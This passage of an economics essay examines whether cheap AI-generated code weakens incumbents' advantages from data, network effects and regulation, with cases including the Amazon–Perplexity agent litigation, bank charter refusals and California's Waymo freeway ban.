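- Customers have at least another 30 days to retrieve their data.
- Providers may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from January 12, 2027 they may charge nothing for it.
- Software providers must offer open interfaces free of charge or, where no common standard exists, export the data in a widely used format that machines can read.

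The Data Act does not cover programs that customers run on their own computers, as many SAP customers do. It also lets providers keep their trade secrets out of the export and charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the rules for some older contracts. Even with a legal right to export their data, customers who switch must still retrain staff and find undocumented exceptions. But agents have already made moving the data cheap, so that right may now save a customer much more than it would have five years ago.

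Economists who study lock-in tend to support such rules. Farrell and Klemperer argue that dominant firms often profit more from incompatibility, even when it is less efficient, and that firms probably choose it too often.

### Data that belongs to the vendor

The value of a vendor's own data depends on how much the product improves with more of it. Suppose a program's error rate is 5 percent plus 1/√n, where n is the number of records it has learned from. The 5 percent is error that no amount of data can remove.

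| Records | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.00% |
| 1 million | 5.10% |
| 100 million | 5.01% |

An entrant with a million records is only 0.09 percentage points behind an incumbent with a hundred times as many. Few customers would notice.

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) tests whether Amazon's sales forecasts improve with the number of products, N, and the number of periods each product has been on sale, T. In theory, the forecast error falls in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, but the study found that a longer sales history improved the forecasts while more products made almost no difference. Amazon's size therefore gave it little help in predicting demand for any one product. A newcomer needs a year or two of sales history, which it can get without becoming large.

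Small gains in accuracy can still be valuable. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright give the example of systems that warn drivers of collisions. Moderate use might make such a system 90 percent accurate, and reaching 99.99 percent takes far more driving, but buyers pay for the improvement because lives depend on it. If customers in the example above rejected any error rate above 5.05 percent, a vendor would need four million records to sell anything, and the entrant with one million would be shut out.

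In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) model competition between an incumbent and an entrant. Each product has a basic value to customers, and data raises that value up to a limit. The firms compete on price each period and may sell below cost to obtain data. A small example shows that the firm with more data today will not necessarily win.

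1. The incumbent's product is worth $120 a year to each customer, including $20 from data, and it has nothing more to learn. The entrant's product is worth $105 but would be worth $130 after a year of customers' data.
2. To win customers now, the entrant must beat an incumbent that charges no more than its cost, so it sells at $15 below cost.
3. From the second year, its product is better by $10, and it earns $10 a year per customer.
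4. If it values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's, the future profits are worth $90 today. After the $15 loss, it is $75 ahead.

The entrant therefore takes the market. If the incumbent's data had made its product worth $140, the entrant could never have caught up. The outcome depends on how good each product can eventually become and whether the entrant can afford the early losses.

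Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users from learning within one user. Google Maps learns from all drivers, so it improves for new ones too. A smart thermostat learns the habits of one household, which makes that household reluctant to switch but doesn't make the product more attractive to others. Both kinds of learning make it equally easy for a firm to win, but the winner earns less from learning within one user. Combining the two protects a firm most, because customers then want to join whichever product they expect others to choose.

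When a firm uses customer data to make a visible improvement, such as a better screen layout, rivals can copy it without the data. Coding agents weaken this data advantage by making the copying faster. They don't help rivals copy hidden improvements, such as a call centre's knowledge of which staff handle difficult callers best.

### A credit bureau, a legal database and a medical-records vendor

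Data protects a vendor best when it is exclusive, needs constant renewal, and helps customers with rare cases. Rivals can't buy a substitute for exclusive data, and a one-off copy of constantly renewed data goes stale. Extra records remain valuable for rare cases after the average result has stopped improving.

| Vendor | Exclusive | Constantly renewed | Needed for rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Shared among three large bureaus | Yes, usually monthly | Yes, since few borrowers default |
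| Legal database | Court opinions no, editors' additions yes | Yes, with each new ruling | Yes, one overruled precedent can lose a case |
| Medical-records vendor | Patients' records no, pooled research data largely | Yes, with each visit | Yes, for rare diseases |

The credit bureau is the best protected of the three. In the United States, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion receive regular updates from thousands of lenders, and many lenders report to all three, so the bureaus compete with one another using similar data. A newcomer would have to persuade the same lenders to report to it, and free code would not help with that. Lenders have little reason to bother until the newcomer's files are nearly complete, because a missing loan may be the one that the borrower has stopped repaying. Borrowers can share their bank transactions with lenders instead, but these show income and spending and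 give a less complete record of debts.

Legal databases are more exposed. American court opinions carry no copyright, and Harvard Law School's library has put nearly seven million of them online for free. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw adds editors' summaries, a topic index, and a service that tells lawyers whether later courts have overruled a case. AI models can now write passable summaries of opinions, but AI developers cannot safely copy Westlaw's. In 2025 a federal judge found that Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had infringed copyright by using them to train a rival search tool. Ross appealed. The service that tracks overruled cases is harder to replace, because it has to be complete and up to date. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that AI models invented, which makes a reliable collection more valuable. Clio, which sells software to law firms, agreed in 2025 to pay $1 billion for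 the legal database company vLex, which suggests that Clio expects legal data to remain valuable.

A medical-records vendor mostly benefits from the first kind of data advantage. The records concern a hospital's own patients, and American rules require certified vendors to be able to export them in bulk and forbid them to block access without good reason. Epic, which supplies about 42 percent of American acute-care hospitals, keeps its customers mainly because changing systems means retraining thousands of nurses and doctors while they treat patients. But Epic also pools records from participating hospitals, with names removed, in a database called Cosmos that covers hundreds of millions of patients. Doctors can search it for people with the same rare combination of diseases as their patient, and an entrant that copied Epic's software exactly would still lack this data.

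### What general AI models can replace

General AI models have reduced the value of data that teaches a program a skill. Speech recognition is an early example. Dragon, once the leading dictation program, improved as it learned its owner's voice, which gave long-time users a good reason to stay. Hagiu and Wright describe how researchers then trained systems on existing collections of speech, and these systems could understand a new speaker with little or no practice. Many companies now offer transcription, and years of recordings of one customer's voice are worth much less to a vendor.

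Large language models have done the same for many kinds of text. Bloomberg, which sells financial data, trained its own language model in 2023 partly on financial documents it had collected over decades. Later that year, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, a general model, did better than Bloomberg's on several tests of understanding financial text. Banks still pay roughly $30,000 a year for a Bloomberg terminal, because even a model that reads financial news well can't supply the current price of a bond unless somebody collects it. Stack Overflow's archive had no such protection, because models could learn from it how to answer new questions.

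Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), cited by Firooz and colleagues, found that cheaper computing, as when Amazon began renting out its servers, favoured large firms with plenty of data and made industries more concentrated. They also found that language models, which made raw data easier to process, helped smaller firms that used less AI, and concentration fell. In Firooz and colleagues' own economic model, firms that can combine AI with their own data gain from it, and industries at first become more concentrated, but concentration eventually falls as AI spreads to smaller firms.

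## Network effects

A product has a network effect if each user gets more out of it as more people use it. This can happen even if the vendor learns nothing from its customers' data. WhatsApp is useful to people because their friends are on it, and a rival app with better features cannot reach anyone who has not installed it. Economists call this a direct network effect. In the model in Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), people choose a product partly by how many others they expect to join, so expectations alone can decide which of two equally good products wins. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility with rivals' products, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. Email services are compatible with one another. A Gmail user can write to an Outlook user, so Google cannot charge extra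 for the size of Gmail's network.

Other networks connect two groups. Buyers go to a marketplace because the sellers are there, and sellers go because the buyers are. Windows kept its lead over Linux on desktops partly because developers wrote programs for the system with the most users. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) studies how a platform should divide its charges between the two groups. Suppose a card company charges a shop $2 on a $100 purchase and gives the cardholder $1 in rewards, which leaves it $1. It could also earn $1 by charging the shop and the cardholder 50 cents each, but fewer people would carry the card, and shops would then have less reason to accept it. Rochet and Tirole call a market two-sided if the number of transactions depends on how the platform splits its fee as well as on the total.

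An entrant with free code can build a working marketplace within days, but it still has to persuade sellers to list products before there are buyers, or buyers to come before there are many products.

### A free clone against a large network

Suppose a service's monthly value to a user, in dollars, is its quality plus 0.1 for every million users, minus its price. The incumbent has a quality of 5 and 100 million users. A clone has the same quality, is free, and has attracted 1 million of those users. Ignoring price, the incumbent is worth 5 + 10 = $15 a month to a user, and the clone is worth $5.10. The incumbent can therefore charge up to $9.90 a month without giving anyone a reason to leave.

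| Situation | Incumbent's value before price | Free clone's value | Incumbent's highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $15.00 | $5.10 | $9.90 |
| The quality of both rises from 5 to 20 | $30.00 | $20.10 | $9.90 |
| Half of the other 99 million users also use the clone | $15.00 | $10.05 | $4.95 |
| All of them also use the clone | $15.00 | $15.00 | $0 |
| Each million users adds only 0.01 | $6.00 | $5.01 | $0.99 |

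If coding agents improve both products equally, the incumbent's price does not change. The clone could win on quality alone if its quality reached 14.9 while the incumbent's stayed at 5, but the incumbent can also use agents to copy the improvements.

Multi-homing, or using several competing services at once, reduces the price. One person who opens an account on both services gains little, because the clone still reaches only a million people. But if using both costs nothing, everybody can do it. Each user can then reach everyone through either service, so nobody has to pay for the larger one.

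The entrant could also pay people to move. If the incumbent cuts its price to zero, the first person to leave needs $9.90, and each later one needs slightly less as the networks get closer in size. The networks would be equal after 49.5 million people had moved, at an average payment of $4.95 and a total cost of about $245 million. This assumes that people compare the services for only one month and then stay where they are. Google, Microsoft or Meta could afford that many times over, so if paying people were enough, large networks would often lose to rich rivals.

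### Rich challengers and free copies

People get into the habit of checking a service because other people are there, and Google and Microsoft could not create that habit by giving out accounts, hiring a star or buying a phone maker. Google launched the social network Google+ in 2011 to compete with Facebook and gave profiles to many people who already used Gmail or YouTube. When it announced in 2018 that it would close the service to consumers, it disclosed that 90 percent of visits lasted less than five seconds. Microsoft paid the video-game star Tyler Blevins, known as Ninja, to leave Twitch for its own streaming site, Mixer, in 2019, and closed Mixer a year later. It also bought Nokia's phone business for about $7 billion, but few developers wrote apps for Windows phones because few people owned one.

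Comparing services that resemble Twitter comes closer to the free-copy test. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, many of its users looked for alternatives.

| Service | Can others copy the code? | Network at the start | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon | Yes, it is open source | Small | About 2.5 million a month in late 2022, later under 1 million |
| Bluesky | Mostly | None | About 40 million accounts by late 2025 |
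| Threads | No | Instagram's users | 400 million a month by August 2025 |

Twitter, Mastodon and Threads all offer short public posts, replies and reposts. Meta launched Threads in July 2023 and let people sign in with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people. In five days, 100 million people signed up. Meta also advertised Threads inside Instagram, and signing up for Mastodon was more confusing, so the Instagram network does not explain all of the difference in growth. But free code helped Mastodon very little, while Meta successfully challenged Twitter's network by drawing on Instagram's.

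### Networks that fell

Large networks have also collapsed. News Corporation bought MySpace, then the leading social network in the United States, for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for about $35 million in 2011. Facebook had overtaken it by starting at Harvard, where students in 2004 mostly wanted to find other Harvard students. With only a few thousand members, Facebook was more useful there than MySpace was with millions. It then repeated this at one university after another. Real users usually care about a few hundred people, rather than equally about all 100 million as in the numerical example, so an entrant that signs up those few hundred together does not need the rest.

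Skype had hundreds of millions of registered users when Microsoft bought it for $8.5 billion in 2011. In the first months of the pandemic, Zoom went from 10 million daily meeting participants to 300 million because guests could join by clicking a link, without an account. Microsoft closed Skype in 2025, after shifting its own effort to Teams. Ride-hailing networks are also weak, because many drivers keep Uber and Lyft open at the same time and passengers can compare prices in seconds.

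The best measurement of a network effect in a marketplace comes from a merger of pet-sitting websites. In 2017 Rover, an American site where pet owners find sitters, bought its main rival, DogVacay, and closed DogVacay's site. *Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2024) compares areas by the two companies' shares before the merger. The merger added little to Rover's network where Rover already had nearly all the business, but it combined two networks of similar size in evenly divided areas. If network effects were strong, owners in the divided areas should have found sitters more easily afterwards.

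Rover's existing users benefited, but DogVacay's users had worse results and were more likely to leave, apparently because some had preferred how DogVacay worked. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so users on average were not substantially better off with one platform than with two. This suggests that once a platform has enough sitters in an area, more sitters make little difference, and that two platforms can coexist. It is weaker evidence about whether a newcomer with ten sitters could survive, since both companies were already established.

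Cheap code would help such a newcomer more than it helped Mastodon. A new pet-sitting site needs a working product in one city, and it can offer something the leader does not. Agents can also help sitters list on several sites and keep their calendars consistent, as small hotels already do with programs that update their rooms on Booking.com and Airbnb together.

### Stores of answers

Stack Overflow, the website where programmers answer one another's questions, had a two-sided network. People asked there because experts read the site, and experts read it for the interesting questions. Although any rival could have copied its software, no general question site displaced it among programmers. Yet new questions on the site have fallen by about 99 percent since 2022.

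Questions on Stack Overflow peaked at 207,000 a month in March 2014, long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the decline sped up after that. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), cited by Malo and colleagues, compared the site with Russian and Chinese counterparts, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was worse at then. They estimated that ChatGPT had cut activity on Stack Overflow by about 25 percent within six months.

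Most visitors wanted an explanation of an error message, not contact with the experts. An explanation is equally useful whoever wrote it, and AI models could supply one. The site's network was a way of producing answers, and once there was an easier way, each visitor could leave without waiting for others to move to another network. As questions became rarer, experts also had less reason to visit, so the network effect that had built the site sped up its decline.

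People use some sites for other people's company or opinions. Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, had about 116 million daily users in late 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2022, even though AI developers had trained models on its archive as well as Stack Overflow's. Google also began to show Reddit more prominently in search results during those years, so not all of the growth reflects loyalty. A chatbot can replace a forum post about a Python error much more easily than a conversation among people with the same illness.

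### Personal agents

AI models can also weaken a network without replacing what it offers, by making it almost effortless to use several competing networks at once (multi-homing). In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can browse websites and complete purchases when its user authorises them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, October 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). In September OpenAI also launched agents called Dots for its higher-paying subscribers, and on December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse, send email and buy things through whatever accounts a user connects (Fortune, December 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

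A person who wants a pushchair may check Amazon and one other shop, because each search takes time. An agent can check thirty shops and put together its own selection from many small sellers, so the shopper needs Amazon's huge selection much less. The agent also becomes the place where the shopper starts. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes this as part of a larger fight over who will control the customer relationship.

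In 2008 a start-up called Power Ventures offered a website that gathered a person's contacts and messages from several social networks on one page, which would have made multi-homing easy. The software worked well enough, but Facebook told Power to stop, blocked it and sued. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled that by carrying on after Facebook's demand, Power had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing computers without authorisation.

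### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI search start-up Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to be open about its agent and of using it to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's store. Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

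The courts disagreed about whether Perplexity's Comet browser needed Amazon's permission, or only the user's, to enter a user's Amazon account. On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet had entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect. The court cancelled the order on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled on this question before.

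McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main steps of the opinion:

1. The act applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation.
2. Comet's assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
3. The person who accesses Amazon is therefore the user, who does so from their own computer.
4. Perplexity does not access Amazon's computers, so Amazon is unlikely to win under this act or its Californian counterpart.

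The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent. Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by AI agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

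The judges limited Perplexity's victory to the meaning of "access" in the computer-fraud laws and to the facts before them, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its site through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, whom Amazon could now try to sue instead. He also expects courts to look closely at what an agent's maker does on users' behalf, and to hold the maker responsible if it does too much.

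Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had agreed to.

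The August ruling may help Meta less than it helped Perplexity. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, whereas the judges reasoned that Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers. A court could find that Meta, rather than the user, accesses the store.

### What Amazon is protecting

Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' passwords and ignores the personalisation in Amazon's store. Meta replies that the assistant cannot see passwords or payment details, which stay in secure storage. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to food-delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The security concern is reasonable, since an agent that holds a password can do a lot of damage. But Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature has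 ordered goods from other companies' websites since 2025, and some small retailers complained in early 2026 that Amazon had listed their products without asking.

Amazon also has a financial reason to block AI shopping agents. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. In Rochet and Tirole's terms, it charges buyers little and charges sellers for the buyers' attention. If a fifth of purchases went through agents that ignored ads, and ad revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $14 billion a year. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to "bombard" users with ads and promote its own AI tools (Atkins 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

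Shopify, which supplies merchants with software for their online shops, gave Muse access. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) expects retailers that sell shoppers' attention to resist agents and others to welcome them. Shopify earns money when its merchants make sales, so it loses little if an agent brings the buyer. Amazon is also working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

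### Which networks agents can undo

Agents threaten a network most when one side can use them without the other side's help. A shopper's agent can buy a standard product, such as a phone charger, from any shop that stocks it, even if the shop has no agent. Shoppers still have to trust the seller, and they may keep choosing Amazon for its fast delivery, but those advantages do not depend on how many other people use Amazon.

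In messaging, legal rights of access probably matter more than the cost of code. An AI agent could read all of a person's messaging apps and send each reply through whichever app the recipient uses, so the recipient would not have to change anything, but the owner of an app can refuse the agent access. In January 2026 Meta barred general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, although Italy's competition authority had ordered it in December 2025 to suspend the rule there. The European Union requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with smaller services that ask, and the first two connected in late 2025.

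An agent can post the same video on five social networks, which gives a new network content, but it cannot make the author's friends watch it there. An agent might also merge several feeds into one, as Power Ventures tried to do, and people could then follow a new network without forming a new habit. The large networks earn their money from advertising, so they have the same reason as Amazon to prevent this.

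Programs for working together, such as shared document and design editors, have network effects inside each organisation. Multi-homing does not weaken these effects, because a team that edits copies of a document in two programs soon has two different documents. But a manager can tell the whole team to switch on the same day, while a group of friends on a social network has no one who can do that. Agents that convert the files make switching easier, so these network effects behave more like ordinary switching costs.

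Where agents succeed, market power may move to their owners. *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Armstrong, 2006) showed that if buyers use one platform while sellers use several, each platform has a monopoly over access to its own buyers and can charge sellers heavily for it. A shopper who gives one assistant their addresses, tastes and payment details may use only that assistant. If a shop makes $10 on an order and can reach that shopper only through the assistant, the assistant's owner can demand almost all of it. The shop can refuse if the shopper also opens the shop's own app now and then.

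Amazon is betting that people who find Muse blocked will go to Amazon themselves. Southwest Airlines made a similar bet when it kept its fares off most online travel agencies for decades, until it began selling through Expedia in 2025. Small shops usually cannot take that risk, because a shopper whose agent is blocked will probably buy from another shop without noticing.

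## Regulation, licences and liability

A company with a perfect copy of a bank's software could not take deposits, because it would have no banking licence. In some markets, rules keep competitors out however little the code costs, usually for reasons of safety. They do this in four main ways:

- **Licences.** A regulator decides who may sell, and sometimes how many firms may.
- **Fixed costs.** Compliance staff, reports and audits cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. A bill of $2 million a year takes 20 percent of revenue from a firm that earns $10 million, but 0.2 percent from one that earns $1 billion.
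- **Waiting.** Many business customers ask a vendor for a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor's opinion on whether its security controls worked over a period of usually three to twelve months. An agent can write the security policies in an afternoon, but the vendor still has to wait out the period.
- **Liability.** Customers want a supplier that can pay if the software causes a loss.

### Permission in the free-entry model

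In the free-entry model, an industry with revenue of $1 billion has room for ten firms if entry costs $10 million. Suppose part of this cost pays for code, which then becomes a hundred times cheaper, and the rest pays for the licences, certificates and compliance staff that a firm needs before its first sale.

| Original entry cost | New entry cost | Firms | Margin over price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
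| $9 million code, $1 million permission | $1.09 million | About 30 | 3.3% | $93.07 |
| $2 million code, $8 million permission | $8.02 million | About 11 | 9.0% | $98.85 |
| The same, but permission also costs half as much | $4.02 million | About 16 | 6.3% | $96.09 |

Where regulatory permission is most of the cost, cheap code makes room for only one more firm. Halving the cost of permission would make room for about three more, even if code stayed as expensive as before.

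If the regulator issues only ten licences, no more firms can enter when software becomes cheap. Each of the ten firms still earns $10 million before entry cost, so when that cost falls to $1.09 million, a licence becomes worth up to $8.9 million. New York City limited its taxis the same way, and in 2014 a taxi permit sold for more than $1 million. The price then collapsed because Uber's drivers worked under a different kind of licence that the city did not limit at the time.

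### Banking and payments

A national bank in the United States needs a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. To take insured deposits, it also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). When it approved Erebor Bank, the FDIC (2025) listed the seven factors it must consider, including the bank's capital, its expected earnings, the character and fitness of its managers, and the risk to the insurance fund. Good software may help a bank satisfy some of these factors, but it isn't enough on its own to satisfy any of them.

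Erebor's engineers are writing its core banking system from scratch, according to American Banker's *FDIC approves Erebor Bank's deposit insurance application*, but the bank must still start with $276 million of capital. It must also keep capital of at least 12 percent of its assets for three years, which limits it to about $2.3 billion of assets. Smaller banks need less capital, but raising it can still delay them. American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* (2026) describes how the organisers of BankMiami quickly raised most of a required $32.5 million, then waited six months before they could finish. Only four new banks opened in the United States in 2025.

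Unlike the entry cost in the model, capital stays with the bank, which can lend it out. But if investors want 12 percent a year and the money earns 4 percent until the bank finds enough borrowers, the gap on $32.5 million of capital costs $2.6 million a year.

Wise, a British payments company, shows that a company with working software can still be refused a bank charter. *Wise to refile US trust bank charter application after OCC rejection* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that Wise already holds licences to transmit money in 48 US states and four territories, and more than 80 licences worldwide. In June 2025 it applied to charter a trust bank, which might have given it direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) refused 13 months later. A start-up with a payroll of $300,000 a month would have spent $3.9 million on salaries during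 that wait.

The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026) gives two main reasons. State regulators had found serious faults in Wise's anti-money-laundering controls, including late reports of suspicious activity. The proposed managers and directors also lacked experience in these controls and in running a trust business. Better software might have fixed some of the faults, such as unreliable data for monitoring transactions, but it could not have provided the experience.

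Pizzolato (2026), in *How Wise's OCC rejection creates demand for bank AML experts*, notes that Wise's rejection was the OCC's first public refusal of a fintech (financial technology company) after more than two dozen approvals in 2026, and expects fintechs to recruit compliance experts from banks. In August the OCC also turned down Bunq, a Dutch digital bank, over concerns about its financial resources, business plan and managers' competence (Law360, *OCC Denies EU Fintech's Charter Bid Over 'Significant' Gaps*).

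The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association of incumbent banks, had urged the OCC to reject Wise's application, partly because of the company's compliance failures (ICBA's *OCC Denial of Wise’s Application Highlights Deficiencies* (2026)). The association's members benefit if fewer newcomers get charters, but the failures were real, and state regulators had already fined Wise for them.

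### Medical software

In the United States, a program that looks for disease in an X-ray is a medical device, and its maker usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The common route, called 510(k), requires the maker to show that the program is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA charged $26,067 for this review in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, or $6,517 for a small business, and aims to decide within 112 days on average. If no similar product exists, the maker may need full approval, which has a standard fee of $579,272.

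The fees are usually a small part of the cost. The maker also has to run a documented quality system, show that the program is secure against attack, and often test it on images from several hospitals and compare its results with radiologists' judgments. Agents can write the program and much of the documentation, but they cannot supply the patient images or the radiologists' judgments.

The 510(k) route also helps imitators. Once one company has obtained clearance, its rivals can cite its product as the comparison for theirs. The maker of a new kind of device therefore pays for evidence that makes entry cheaper for later firms.

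European Union rules can protect medical device vendors from customers that could build their own devices. A hospital may build a device for its own use only if it can justify that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Being able to build a good substitute for less money is not enough. The European Commission proposed a broad simplification of the device rules in December 2025.

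### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways by restricting the company's deployment and driverless testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said nobody was hurt near the construction site.

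Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only markets that had them. It was the company's second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo's cars could drive on a freeway as well on November 12 as on November 10. Waymo must improve the software that caused the problem, but it also needs the DMV's approval before its cars can return to California's freeways. A rival with a perfect copy of the software would be further behind, because it would need its own DMV permits, proof that it could pay $5 million in damages, and a permit from the state's utilities commission before it could charge passengers.

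Losing a permit can end a business. In October 2023 California's DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

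Waymo calculates that its cars have been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, as Fortune reported in November 2026. That average is weak evidence about the risk to road workers behind a barrier, whom the DMV also has to protect. The ban restricts the leading driverless company, not a newcomer, and its immediate beneficiaries are taxis and ride-hailing services with human drivers, which can still take the freeway to the airport.

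### Who pays when software fails

A company that sells a faulty program is generally responsible for it, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. AI suppliers' standard terms usually disclaim responsibility for faulty output, although several suppliers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims. A small vendor that builds its product with agents therefore carries nearly the same legal risk as a large one but has much less money to cover claims.

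Suppose a payroll program has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a customer a $30 million loss. An established vendor that accepts full liability can pay all of it. A start-up with only $2 million could sign the same contract, but the customer would bear the other $28 million, an expected cost of $280,000 a year. If the established vendor charges less than that, the customer should choose it even if the start-up's program is free. A customer that builds its own program bears the whole loss.

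A start-up can make up for its lack of money with insurance, but this may be getting harder. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. However, some newer firms sell cover specifically for AI agents.

New EU liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. People injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, and may also be able to claim for damaged property or lost personal data. Businesses cannot use these rules to recover their own losses, so they still depend mainly on their contracts. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

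Security rules add to the work of certification. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products, including software, to meet security standards from December 2027, with no exception for code written by AI. Most makers may assess themselves, but some sensitive products need an outside assessor. In 2025 Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 AI models 80 coding tasks and found known kinds of security flaw in 45 percent of the results. Models have improved since, and a company can have other agents look for flaws, but makers of those sensitive products still have to satisfy the assessor.

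### What the GDPR did to concentration

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organisations use personal data, is the best-studied case of a rule that may have helped large technology firms. Enforcement began on May 25, 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked more than 27,000 websites throughout that year, visiting each one repeatedly while appearing to be a user in France and recording which outside vendors it used for purposes such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement.

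| Average or index | Before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per site | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| HHI, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

After the GDPR, websites dropped vendors, mostly small ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Among vendors other than Google's and Facebook's, concentration fell slightly. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may see large vendors as better or legally safer. If so, the GDPR helped Google partly because Google's customers feared liability, and a small vendor could not have prevented this by making its own compliance cheaper.

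Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until late 2020, so websites had little reason to stay cautious. Advertising, which regulators criticised most, remained more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison and did not observe prices, so they cannot say whether Google could charge more.

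Visitors also moved away from small websites. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and estimates that the GDPR reduced weekly visits by 4.9 percent after three months and by 10 percent after 18 months, though nearly a quarter of the sites gained visits. The smallest sites had the largest losses, and the losses grew as enforcement increased.

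The evidence on mobile apps is weaker. One study attributed the disappearance of a third of the apps in Google's store to the GDPR. Kollnig and Binns (2022) reply in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Apple's store had no similar drop and that Google was itself removing apps at the time. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in which companies tracked users through Android apps in Britain. Together, the studies suggest that the GDPR favoured large firms somewhat, and more where regulators enforced it.

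### Cheaper compliance and changing rules

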